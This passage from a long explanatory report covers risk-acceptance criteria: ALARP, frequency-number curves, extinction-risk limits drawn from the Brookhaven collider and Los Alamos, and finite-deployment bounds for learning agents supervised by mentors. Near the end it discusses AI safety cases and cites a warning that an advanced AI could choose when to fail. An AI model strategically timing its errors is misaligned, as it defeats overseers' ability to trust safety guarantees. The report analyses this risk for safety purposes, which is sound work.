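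Defenders of the benchmarks reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements. An operator may stop earlier if going further isn't reasonably practicable. ONR accepts that operators and regulators have sometimes interpreted the law in ways that led to disproportionate results, but it defends the framework. The Taskforce agrees that the framework can work well. It wants regulators to presume that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. This would make decisions more predictable, but the duty to keep improving would mostly end once a risk was broadly acceptable.

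The legal test is also in dispute. In a 2011 judgment quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The Taskforce would replace the test with simple proportionality, which would remove much of the bias toward safety.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to have experts clarify the boundaries, but it did not reopen the framework. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications, including risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026)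 that the government's nuclear reforms rest on assumption and downplay safety risks. Outside the nuclear industry, HSE (2025) is updating its guidance but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

Other critics object to putting a monetary value on preventing a death. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that using consistent values directs money where it protects people best. Decisions made without an explicit value still imply one, and sometimes a strange one. The Taskforce cites a £100 million tunnel that protects about 300 bats from a railway. That is more than £300,000 per bat, or about a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. In the shutoff valve example, the exact value matters less than the estimated frequency of leaks. Valuing each prevented death at £1 million instead of £1.65 million raises the factor from 4.5 to 7.5, while a tenfold error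 in the frequency changes it tenfold.

The operator also does its own calculations, and it has an incentive to exaggerate costs and understate risks. To guard against this, HSE requires the operator to prove its case to inspectors, who can reject inflated costs. The Taskforce found the opposite bias in the nuclear industry, where operators often add precautions because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million on one program of work by arguing for less elaborate earthquake protection. Both outcomes depend on how well the regulator can judge the operator's case, and judging it is hardest when the technology is new and few people outside the company understand it.

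Finally, an operator can divide a hazard into parts that each pass. If a plant has 20 hazards, and each gives the same neighbor a 1 in 2 million chance of death per year, each hazard is broadly acceptable, but the neighbor's total risk is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the boundary. Dividing hazards can also make a precaution look too expensive. A valve that protects against five similar leaks might have a disproportion factor of 10 for each leak alone, but only 2 for all five together.

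Within a single site, inspectors can prevent this by considering the total risk to the most exposed person and the combined benefits of each precaution. Preventing it is harder when several organizations are involved, because each is responsible only for the hazards it controls. The Taskforce gives the example of a dockyard that affects safety at sea by delaying safety improvements. It recommends managing the total risk across all the organizations and dividing it among them from the top down. The UK government has agreed to put one body in charge of the combined risk from defense nuclear programs and another in charge of the risk from decommissioning civil nuclear sites.

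## Should the limit be stricter when one accident could kill millions or everyone?

Adding up every hazard that one person faces doesn't account for how many people face them. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Nobody's individual risk from it would exceed HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk, but the expected deaths would be 8,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the British limit for the public, the expected deaths would be 800,000 a year, and humanity would have about a 1% chance of extinction each century.

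A hazard that killed 8,000 people separately every year would give each person the same one-in-a-million risk, but the death toll would hardly vary and humanity would survive. The machine would go nearly every year without killing anyone, but if it did kill, it would kill everyone. A limit on individual risk doesn't account for whether people would die separately or all at once.

The theorems about learning agents treat catastrophes of every size alike, so the designer has to decide whether to set a smaller δ for extinction than for a fatal crash.

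### Frequency-number curves

Regulators use the term "societal risk" for the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. They plot it on a frequency-number (FN) curve, with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis.

For example, suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
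|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00115 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00015 |
| Toxic cloud | 300 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the height of the curve, which is the running total of the frequencies from the bottom of the table up. Because the frequencies are added together, an operator can't make the plant look safer by splitting one kind of accident into several rarer ones.

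A regulator can then draw a limit line and require the curve to stay below it:

**frequency of accidents that kill N or more ≤ C / N^α**

C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. The usual argument for the steeper line is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents.

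The square also follows from a rule that a Dutch committee on flood defenses proposed. A chapter of an engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, explains that the committee wanted to limit this sum for the whole country:

**expected deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation of deaths per year**

A 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100 both give 0.01 expected deaths a year. But the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second, so expected deaths plus three standard deviations comes to 0.31 and 3.01. In general, a rare accident with probability *p* and N deaths has a standard deviation of about N√*p*, which is much larger than its expected deaths, N*p*. To keep the standard deviation constant as N grows, *p* must fall in proportion to 1/N².

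### The British and Dutch criteria

The British criterion is a single point. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 (0.0002) per year. The plant in the table passes, because its frequency for such accidents is 0.00015. If HSE drew a proportional line through that point, the plant would fail at 300 deaths, where the line would allow a frequency of 0.000033.

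HSE took the criterion from a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the reports on the installations' risk, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgment into a number for other major industrial sites. So the criterion reflects what one government tolerated in one case, much like the aviation limit that regulators took from accident records.

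The Dutch line for industrial sites was 10⁻³/N² per year for accidents with N or more deaths. It allowed accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. At 50 deaths, it was 500 times stricter than the British criterion. But the line was a reference value, so officials could approve a site above it if they gave reasons. They also had to justify approving a site below it.

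Dutch law no longer requires the calculation. A new planning act took effect on 1 January 2024, according to ODRU (2026), an environmental agency in the Utrecht region. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that the act replaces the FN curve with maps of the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Officials must still consider the chance that an accident at a site kills ten or more people, and may still calculate the curve if they find it useful.

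### Extending the curves to everyone

The table gives maximum frequencies per year. It extends the British point in two ways, making the limit inversely proportional to either the number of deaths or the square of that number, and adds the Dutch line for comparison.

| Deaths | British point, in proportion | British point, with the square | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
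| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

For human extinction, the British point implies a limit of about one in a trillion per year if limits are inversely proportional to the number of deaths, and about 10⁻²⁰ per year if they are inversely proportional to its square. The first limit allows an average of one death per hundred years, the same as the British point allows for an accident that kills exactly 50.

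These numbers illustrate how the curves behave, and no regulator has adopted them. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. According to HSE, the worst accident in Western Europe between 1945 and 1992 was a wave over the top of an Italian dam that killed more than 2,000 people. Extinction would kill about four million times as many. Nobody chose the two slopes with extinction in mind, and at that scale the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of more than 100 million.

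The height of the limit line also depends on what it was designed for. TU Delft shows that the Dutch constant of 10⁻³ follows from the committee's formula if the country divides its permitted risk among 1,000 independent sites. A different number of sites would give a different constant. A curve that counts only deaths also treats the loss of all eight billion people as barely worse than the loss of 7.9 billion, even though only the second leaves any survivors.

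### The atomic bomb

Scientists at Los Alamos considered the possibility of a global catastrophe before they tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. They worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. (Some AI researchers have since named a measure, the "Compton constant", after him.)

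Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that he could find no source for the figure. In their Los Alamos analysis, Konopinski and colleagues argued from established physics that the atmosphere wouldn't burn. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no estimate of the risk and nothing from which anyone could calculate one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

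Kent still takes it seriously as evidence of what Compton would have accepted, because Compton never corrected the interview. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing that risk against a world war, and the people who would have borne it had no say.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the planet. Physicists looked most closely at a scenario involving strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual form of matter. If negatively charged strangelets could exist, and the collider made one that survived, it might absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

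Two groups of physicists argued that theory made this extremely unlikely. They also derived limits on the risk from astronomy. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon or set off more exploding stars than astronomers see. The group that Brookhaven relied on, Busza and colleagues, used the Moon. Dar and colleagues, from the European laboratory CERN, used the stars. In Kent's summary, their limits on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years were as follows:

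| Argument | Limit over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive. Dar and colleagues called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that the government would never have authorized the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The head of the CERN panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

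Kent's argument is more convincing. Without the multiplication, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ looks like one a person might ignore in daily life, because people normally judge such numbers as risks to themselves. The physicists also made obvious arithmetic errors. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that period their own limit would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In an early draft, Busza and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent objected, and said they weren't trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

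These numbers are ceilings on the risk, not estimates of it. The Moon's survival is consistent with zero risk, which Kent thinks current theory implies. But a ceiling reassures people only if they would accept a risk that high. The calculations also rest on assumptions. For example, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* raises the possibility that strangelets become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main ingredient of stars, but not after absorbing heavier nuclei.

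### Kent's proposed limits

Kent wanted a limit that society had agreed before anyone proposed a risky experiment. He started from British guidance on burying radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. An accident of the kind the guidance covered would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so Kent divided the limit by a billion:

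**10⁻⁶ / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵ per year**

He regards this as the most that consistency would allow, with no extra aversion to large disasters and no value on future lives. It is about a thousand times stricter than the proportional extension of the British criterion, although both scale with deaths. The difference comes from where they start. HSE's point marks the edge of what is intolerable, while one in a million was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. The same guidance set its general upper limit at 1 in 100,000, which would have given Kent 10⁻¹⁴. (It did have a separate limit of one in a million for rare natural events.)

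He then adds future generations. If ten billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the Earth's remaining billion years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the collider with natural dangers. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might not kill everyone, so the natural risk of extinction from asteroids is around 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. By this "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural risk. Kent objects that an unavoidable risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

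### Samples from Mars

Space agencies face a similar question about bringing rocks back from Mars, because nobody can rule out that the rocks contain something alive and harmful. In 2012, a study group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilized particle 0.01 micrometers across or larger should be below one in a million. The group kept the probability used in earlier plans but reduced the particle size from 0.2 micrometers to cover viruses and similar carriers of genes.

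This figure limits the chance that a particle escapes. An escape would be catastrophic only if the particle contained something that could survive on Earth, spread and do enormous harm. The chance of extinction from a mission would be below one in a trillion only if an escaped particle had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That condition is probably met, but nobody has the data to calculate it. Martian meteorites have landed on Earth throughout its history, which is reassuring in the same way as the Moon's survival. They are an imperfect comparison, though, because a sealed tube on a short flight would protect an organism better than a rock that drifts through space for ages.

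### Arguments for a limit stricter than proportional

A proportional limit treats each death as equally bad, however many others die at the same time. That is hard to defend for extinction because nobody would be left to recover. By contrast, after an explosion that kills 1,000 people, survivors can treat the injured, find the cause and change the rules. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related distinction in an economic model, where having children can partly make up for the risk that individuals die, but not for the risk that everyone does.

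The larger argument concerns people who haven't been born. Kent suggests comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. The two kill nearly the same number of people, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on the generations that would have followed.

In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derives limits from three obligations: to be fair to future generations, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep options open for those who come later. All the limits are at or below 10⁻²⁰. That number is close to the limit given by extending the British criterion with the square, but the reasoning is unrelated, so neither result supports the other.

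Limits like these depend heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. Kent's factor of ten million assumes a billion years. If humanity instead faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every century from other causes, its expected future is about 1,000 more centuries, and the factor falls to about 1,000. Kent's limit would then be 10⁻¹⁸ per year instead of 10⁻²². Oddly, a new project would be allowed to add more risk if the world were already more dangerous.

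Philosophers also disagree about whether preventing a life from starting is a loss. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that, other things equal, a world where a couple doesn't have a third child is exactly as good as one where they do. If that holds for everyone who might ever live, the 10¹⁷ lives that extinction would prevent don't count, and most of the case for tightening the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² disappears. Kent cites the radioactive waste guidance in his support because it gives future people at least as much protection as people alive now, but that guidance is about protecting people who will exist, not about making sure that they exist.

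Even risk aversion doesn't clearly favor a stricter limit. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that preventing extinction makes a long happy future more likely, but also a long miserable one. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities might worry more about the misery than about extinction.

### The cost of a strict limit

A very strict limit could rule out activities that do far more good than harm. HSE notes that electricity gives each person in Britain roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, yet saves many more lives by powering homes and life-support machines. Kent accepts that a physics experiment might similarly lead to a discovery that saves huge numbers of people, and that the chance of this needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he insists that anyone who defends an experiment by its possible benefits should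 admit that the risk isn't negligible and argue that it is worth taking, whereas the physicists at Brookhaven had argued only that it was negligible.

Estimates for biology show how much a strict limit might exclude. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly chance that a genetically engineered pandemic causes extinction, defined as a fall to below 5,000 people, once such a pandemic becomes possible. Forecasters with strong records put the chance at about 1.6 in a million, and experts in the field put it at 230 in a million. Even the lower estimate is more than a million times the proportional limit of 10⁻¹². If that estimate is roughly right, a government that enforced the limit would have to stop much of modern biology, including work on vaccines, or find safeguards that reduce the risk a millionfold.

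The benefit needed to justify a given risk depends on how valuable the future would be without the new technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides whether to build advanced AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In some versions of the model, the future without AI has infinite value, so the planner refuses any extinction risk. Discounting the future more heavily has mixed effects, because it gives less weight to both later risk and later growth.

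Refusing a technology can also leave people exposed to a danger it would have removed. Suppose an asteroid-deflection system would prevent nearly all of a natural extinction risk of 10⁻⁹ per year, but has a 10⁻¹¹ chance per year of steering an asteroid into the Earth by mistake. A limit of 10⁻¹² on each activity would forbid the system, even though it would make extinction by asteroid almost 100 times less likely. In a case like this, it makes more sense to limit humanity's total risk. But then someone has to estimate both the risk a technology adds and the risk it removes, and its developers have a reason to exaggerate the danger they promise to prevent.

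## Can a guarantee in the limit be turned into a number for a finite deployment?

Regulators set risk limits for a year, a flight hour or some other finite period. To compare a learning agent with one of these limits, a designer has to apply an asymptotic theorem to a specific number of decisions. The bound that Plaut and colleagues prove for an agent that asks a mentor for help allows this, but it depends on several constants whose values nobody knows.

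Their bound on the agent's risk of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own risk, is of order

**(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T**

The simplest approach is to assign the value 1 to d, L, σ and the constant factor that "of order" leaves out. The results illustrate how the formula behaves but don't estimate the risk of any real agent.

An agent that makes one decision a second makes about 3.2 × 10⁹ decisions in a century. With one input dimension, the bound for the century is the natural logarithm of that number (about 21.9) divided by its cube root (about 1,467), or about 1.5%.

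| Input dimensions | Bound for a century | Decisions needed for a bound of one in a million, ignoring the logarithm | Decisions needed, with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 28% | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| 10 | Above 100% | 10¹²⁶ | 10¹⁸¹ |

At one decision a second, 10¹⁸ decisions take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. With ten dimensions, the bound for a century is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any level of risk.

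The unknown constants affect the required run length much more than they affect the bound. If their combined value is 10 instead of 1, the bound for a century rises from 1.5% to 15%. But the run length needed for a bound of one in a million, ignoring the logarithm, rises by a factor of 1,000 with one dimension and 10²¹ with ten.

One case of the proof does give the constants. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the extra risk is at most

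**2dL × T × ε^(1+1/n) × ln(eT/d)**

where e is about 2.718 and ε is the algorithm's main setting. With d and L still at 1, this gives 3.1% for the century. The more general theorem behind the main result also has two logarithms instead of one, and keeping both gives 22%. Theorists often ignore logarithms because they don't affect whether the risk vanishes, but here an extra one raises the bound about fifteenfold.

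These percentages are upper bounds on the risk, not evidence that the agent is dangerous. Each bound has to hold in every environment that meets the proof's assumptions, including the worst, and is calculated as if every mistake did the most harm possible. An agent with a bound of 22% could therefore pose no risk at all, but the designer can't use the bound to rule out a risk that high, much as Mantel and Bryan couldn't rule out a 4.5% risk after 100 mice stayed healthy.

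### The better algorithm in the limit can be worse for a century

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* (Plaut et al.) proves a bound for the newer algorithm. With one input dimension, this bound falls as T^(−1/4) and the older algorithm's falls as T^(−1/3), so the older algorithm looks safer in the limit.

Including the constants changes the comparison. If the Littlestone dimension is finite and the other constants are 1, the newer algorithm's bound for a century is 0.42%, compared with 3.1% for the older one. The newer algorithm also asks on fewer decisions, about 0.4% instead of almost 3%. The older algorithm's bound becomes lower only after about 6 × 10²⁴ decisions, which is more than any machine will make, so a designer who compared only the exponents would choose the wrong algorithm.

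Guarantees about reward can also leave a lot of room over a finite run. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor from all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. Ignoring constants, that allows about 25 days of exceptions in a century, and a catastrophe needs only a moment. (Their safety result is separate.)

### Choosing the run length first

A designer can keep the run length T fixed and reduce the risk by making ε smaller, but this requires more questions.

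Let θ be the extra risk she will allow over the whole run. With one input dimension, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the older algorithm's bound is T × ε². Setting this equal to θ gives the share of decisions on which the agent asks:

**1/(θT)^(1/4) + 1/(θT)^(1/2)**

For a target of one in a million over a century, θT is about 3,156, so the agent asks on about 15% of its decisions, with 13.3% coming from random questions and 1.8% from unfamiliar inputs.

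| Target for the century | Share of decisions on which the agent asks, ignoring logarithms | Share with both logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 1 in a million | 15% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 60% | Every decision |

Under the explicit constants for a finite Littlestone dimension, an agent would have to ask for help about 59% of the time to meet the one-in-a-million target, compared with about 5% under the newer algorithm. Both figures are upper limits, since an agent that keeps seeing familiar inputs would ask less.

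With two-dimensional inputs, the older algorithm would need a random asking rate of about 260% to meet the same target. That is above 100%, so it asks on every decision. The newer one could treat an input as familiar only if it lay within a distance of one millionth of a recorded input. If inputs fell evenly over a square with sides of length 1, circles of that radius around every input from the century would cover only about 1% of the square, so nearly every input would still be unfamiliar. Real inputs often cluster, which would help, but the designer would have to show that they do.

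So she can meet a finite target, but this takes a lot of supervision. Even the 15% figure requires roughly one question every seven seconds, day and night, for a century.

### How much supervision is reasonably practicable?

Under the ALARP rule, the designer would keep buying supervision until any more would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a mentor costs £36 an hour and answers each question in one second, so each answer costs 1p. Tightening the target from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million raises the share of questions from 4.4% to 15%. That adds about 340 million questions over the century, costing £3.4 million, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most about 1 in 10,000. The table values each prevented death at £1.65 million, as in the shutoff valve example.

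| Deaths in the catastrophe | Most deaths that the extra questions can prevent, on average | Value of those deaths | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | £1,600 | About 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | £1.6 million | About 2 |
| 1 million | 100 | £160 million | About 0.02 |

A designer could refuse the extra questions if the catastrophe would kill ten people, but not if it would kill a million. At 10,000 deaths, the decision is close. The risk to each person before the change is about one in a million per year. At that level, British inspectors let an operator refuse a precaution that costs more than about twice its benefit.

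A proven bound is useful here even if it is loose. If the agent's extra risk is at most 1 in 10,000, asking further questions can't reduce the risk by more than that. The designer could therefore use the bound to show that further supervision would be grossly disproportionate, but not that it is worthwhile, because the true risk might already be close to zero. To show that it is worthwhile, she would need to know how much risk the extra questions actually remove. If the bound has unknown constants, she can't make either argument.

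She would also need to know how often the agent asks for help and how much a good answer costs. Liaw and Plaut note that a capable mentor may be too costly or impractical at scale. Self-driving taxis are the closest example of a large fleet that asks for help. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. If 1,000 of those cars were driving at once, and each made one decision a second and asked for help with 15% of them, each staff member would have to answer about two questions a second. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's staff advise the car and don't take over the driving.

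Outsiders can't check how much help such fleets need. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American self-driving companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, a regulator couldn't judge whether more supervision would be reasonably practicable.

### The mentor's own mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the mentor never causes a catastrophe. In general, the theorem guarantees only that

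**agent's risk ≤ mentor's risk + regret**

Suppose the mentor would cause a catastrophe in one run out of 10,000. If the designer reduces the regret to one in a million, she can claim only that the agent's risk is at most 101 in a million. Even with zero regret, she couldn't claim a bound below 100 in a million. The agent might be safer than its mentor by luck, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

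The mentor's risk also limits the value of asking more questions. Reducing the regret from 10 in a million to 1 in a million raises the share of questions from 8% to 15% in the simplest calculation, but the total risk the designer can claim falls only from 110 to 101 in a million. She might do better to improve the mentor.

Even one failure in 10,000 runs is a lot to ask of a person when each run lasts a century. In a report for an American electricity research institute, Parry explains that models of human error by nuclear operators rest on sparse data and sometimes give probabilities so low that people doubt them. Analysts have therefore proposed minimum values to use instead, commonly between one in 10,000 and one in a million for a single task. Even if a mentor had only a one-in-a-million chance of error each time a mistake could be fatal, 100 such occasions would add up to a risk of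 1 in 10,000.

A second mentor could help. If either of two mentors can stop a fatal action, and each independently misses it once in 10,000 times, both will miss it once in 100 million. But two people who have the same training and see the same misleading screen are unlikely to fail independently.

Asking the mentor more questions may also make the answers worse. The theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but someone who answers a question every seven seconds will get tired and may start to approve whatever seems normal.

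### A vanishing total and a yearly limit

A total risk that vanishes as the run gets longer may seem a stricter standard than a constant risk of one in a million per year, because the constant risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. The table compares the two, again with one input dimension and the unknown constants set to 1.

| Length of run | Bound from the vanishing guarantee | Total risk at one in a million per year |
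|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | 0.0001% |
| 100 years | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 0.39% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.10% | 63% |

Over a century, the yearly limit is about 150 times stricter than the vanishing guarantee, which becomes the stricter of the two only after almost 5,000 years. Each row of the middle column describes a different agent, so leaving the one-year agent switched on would not achieve the 0.10% figure.

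A limit on the total risk also doesn't determine when the risk occurs. If the chance of catastrophe over a century is at most 1 in 10,000, the average is at most one in a million per year. But nearly all of that risk could fall in the first year, when the agent has learned the least. To guarantee a risk of at most one in a million in every year, the designer would have to bound each year separately or limit the century's total to one in a million.

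An operator can meet a yearly limit every year while the total risk keeps growing, so a regulator may want limits on both the yearly risk and the total for a system that could run indefinitely.

### Many copies at once

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent for a century and wants less than a one-in-a-million chance that any of them causes a catastrophe. If the copies learn separately, the company would have to limit each one's risk to one in a trillion. Even in the simplest calculation with one dimension, every copy would then ask about every decision.

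If the company instead had the copies share every answer immediately, they would learn like a single agent that makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the copies could then meet the target for the whole fleet by asking about only 0.42% of their decisions, because each answer would help every copy.

That is still about 4,200 questions a second. If each takes a second to answer, the company needs 4,200 mentors on duty at all times, and they would have to answer as if they shared one policy. Real experts disagree, and the proof doesn't cover a mentor whose answers depend on which expert responds.

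The copies also have to learn from each other quickly. In one hour, a million copies make 3.6 billion decisions, more than one agent makes in a century. If they receive updates only once an hour, all of those decisions can follow a mistaken policy that a single answer would have corrected. The familiarity check still limits the harm from each mistake, but the theorem's bound on the number of mistakes no longer holds.

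Sharing answers doesn't reduce the mentor's own risk. If the mentor's policy causes a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 century-long runs, we should expect about 100 catastrophes when a million perfect copies each run for a century.

### What results about the limit are good for

The most important use of these theorems is to show that an agent can be both safe and increasingly independent, which is useful to know before designers look for a practical one. The theorems also help designers decide what to work on. In the first table, going from ten input dimensions to one helps far more than making the run a trillion times longer, so a designer would do well to look for a simpler description of the agent's situation.

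A proof about the limit can also lead to a useful finite bound. Plaut and colleagues note that their theorem includes a rate of convergence, so it bounds how quickly an agent becomes unsafe even when the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe. Better proofs can also reduce the supervision needed for a given target. With the newer algorithm, it fell from about 59% of decisions to 5%.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute sees guarantees in the limit as a compromise between tests on current models, which it thinks may be too weak as evidence of safety, and complete formal verification, which it thinks may be too hard. It wants proofs that a training process reaches some standard given enough data, time and computing power, and separate evidence that the real process reaches that standard. The team admits that it is still far from being able to make such a case.

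*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this approach to an AI system that does research. In training, two models argue about whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest answers win and training leaves only a small error rate. The sketch acknowledges that training might take far too long because of "bad constants or exponents", the same difficulty as with the mentor bounds.

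A small error rate is also enough only if serious harm requires many bad actions. Suppose the system takes a million actions and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, for a total of 100 errors. If causing serious harm takes at least 1,000 bad actions, the system is safe even if it chooses its errors to do as much damage as possible. But if one action can cause a catastrophe, the same error rate offers almost no protection. The institute's team warns that learning theory normally treats the remaining errors as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI could choose when to fail.

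### The case for requiring a finite bound

Some researchers want developers of dangerous systems to prove a bound that applies to the actual deployment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
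- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

One argument for a numerical guarantee is that it would let society set a clear limit, such as a maximum number of accidents of a given size per year. A developer couldn't show that an agent meets such a limit by proving only that its risk eventually vanishes.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10. A verifier that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is at level 6. At level 8, it can stop after a finite time and calculate how much it hasn't covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check. They accept some asymptotic guarantees as part of their framework, but say that strong guarantees need at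 least level 8.

A proof about a finite deployment still depends on the world model. If the model has at most a small probability *q* of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps in the model, the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a system that makes one decision a second for a century, *q* would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to guarantee a risk below one in a million. If *q* were one in a billion, the guaranteed probability of safety would be only about 4%.

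He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, make a less demanding proposal for robots and vehicles. They doubt that anyone can prove a self-driving car safe in every situation. Developers should instead prove that its probability of failure is below a chosen threshold, then improve the car and lower the threshold. Where possible, they would prove that there are no failures at all in some set of situations. For the rest, they would add up four quantities:

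1. the failure rate in simulated tests
2. the possible error from running a limited number of tests
3. the possible error from differences between the simulated machine and the real one
4. the possible error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones

The sum must be below the threshold. If the third or fourth quantity alone could be two in a million, no number of simulated tests would prove a risk below one in a million.

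This approach makes the developer quantify errors that a guarantee in the limit can leave as unknown constants, but the threshold still needs a unit. He et al. give 10⁻⁴ per item as an example for robots that handle objects. A robot that handles 1,000 items a day would fail about once every ten days at that rate, which is acceptable for dropped parcels but not for deaths.

Their method is also easiest to apply to a machine that doesn't change after testing. If the machine keeps learning, a proof about one version may not apply to the next. The developer would have to repeat the proof after each update or prove something about the learning process. Regret bounds do the latter, so a finite bound for a learning agent could combine the two approaches by pairing a theorem with explicit constants for how the agent learns with measured limits on how far the real deployment can depart from the theorem's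 assumptions.

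## Can anyone show that a system meets a very low target?

A test can rule out a rare failure only if it lasts long enough that the failure would probably have happened. For the targets that regulators set, such a test usually takes far longer than anyone can wait. A mathematical proof can give a much lower risk figure without the wait, but it depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

### The rule of three

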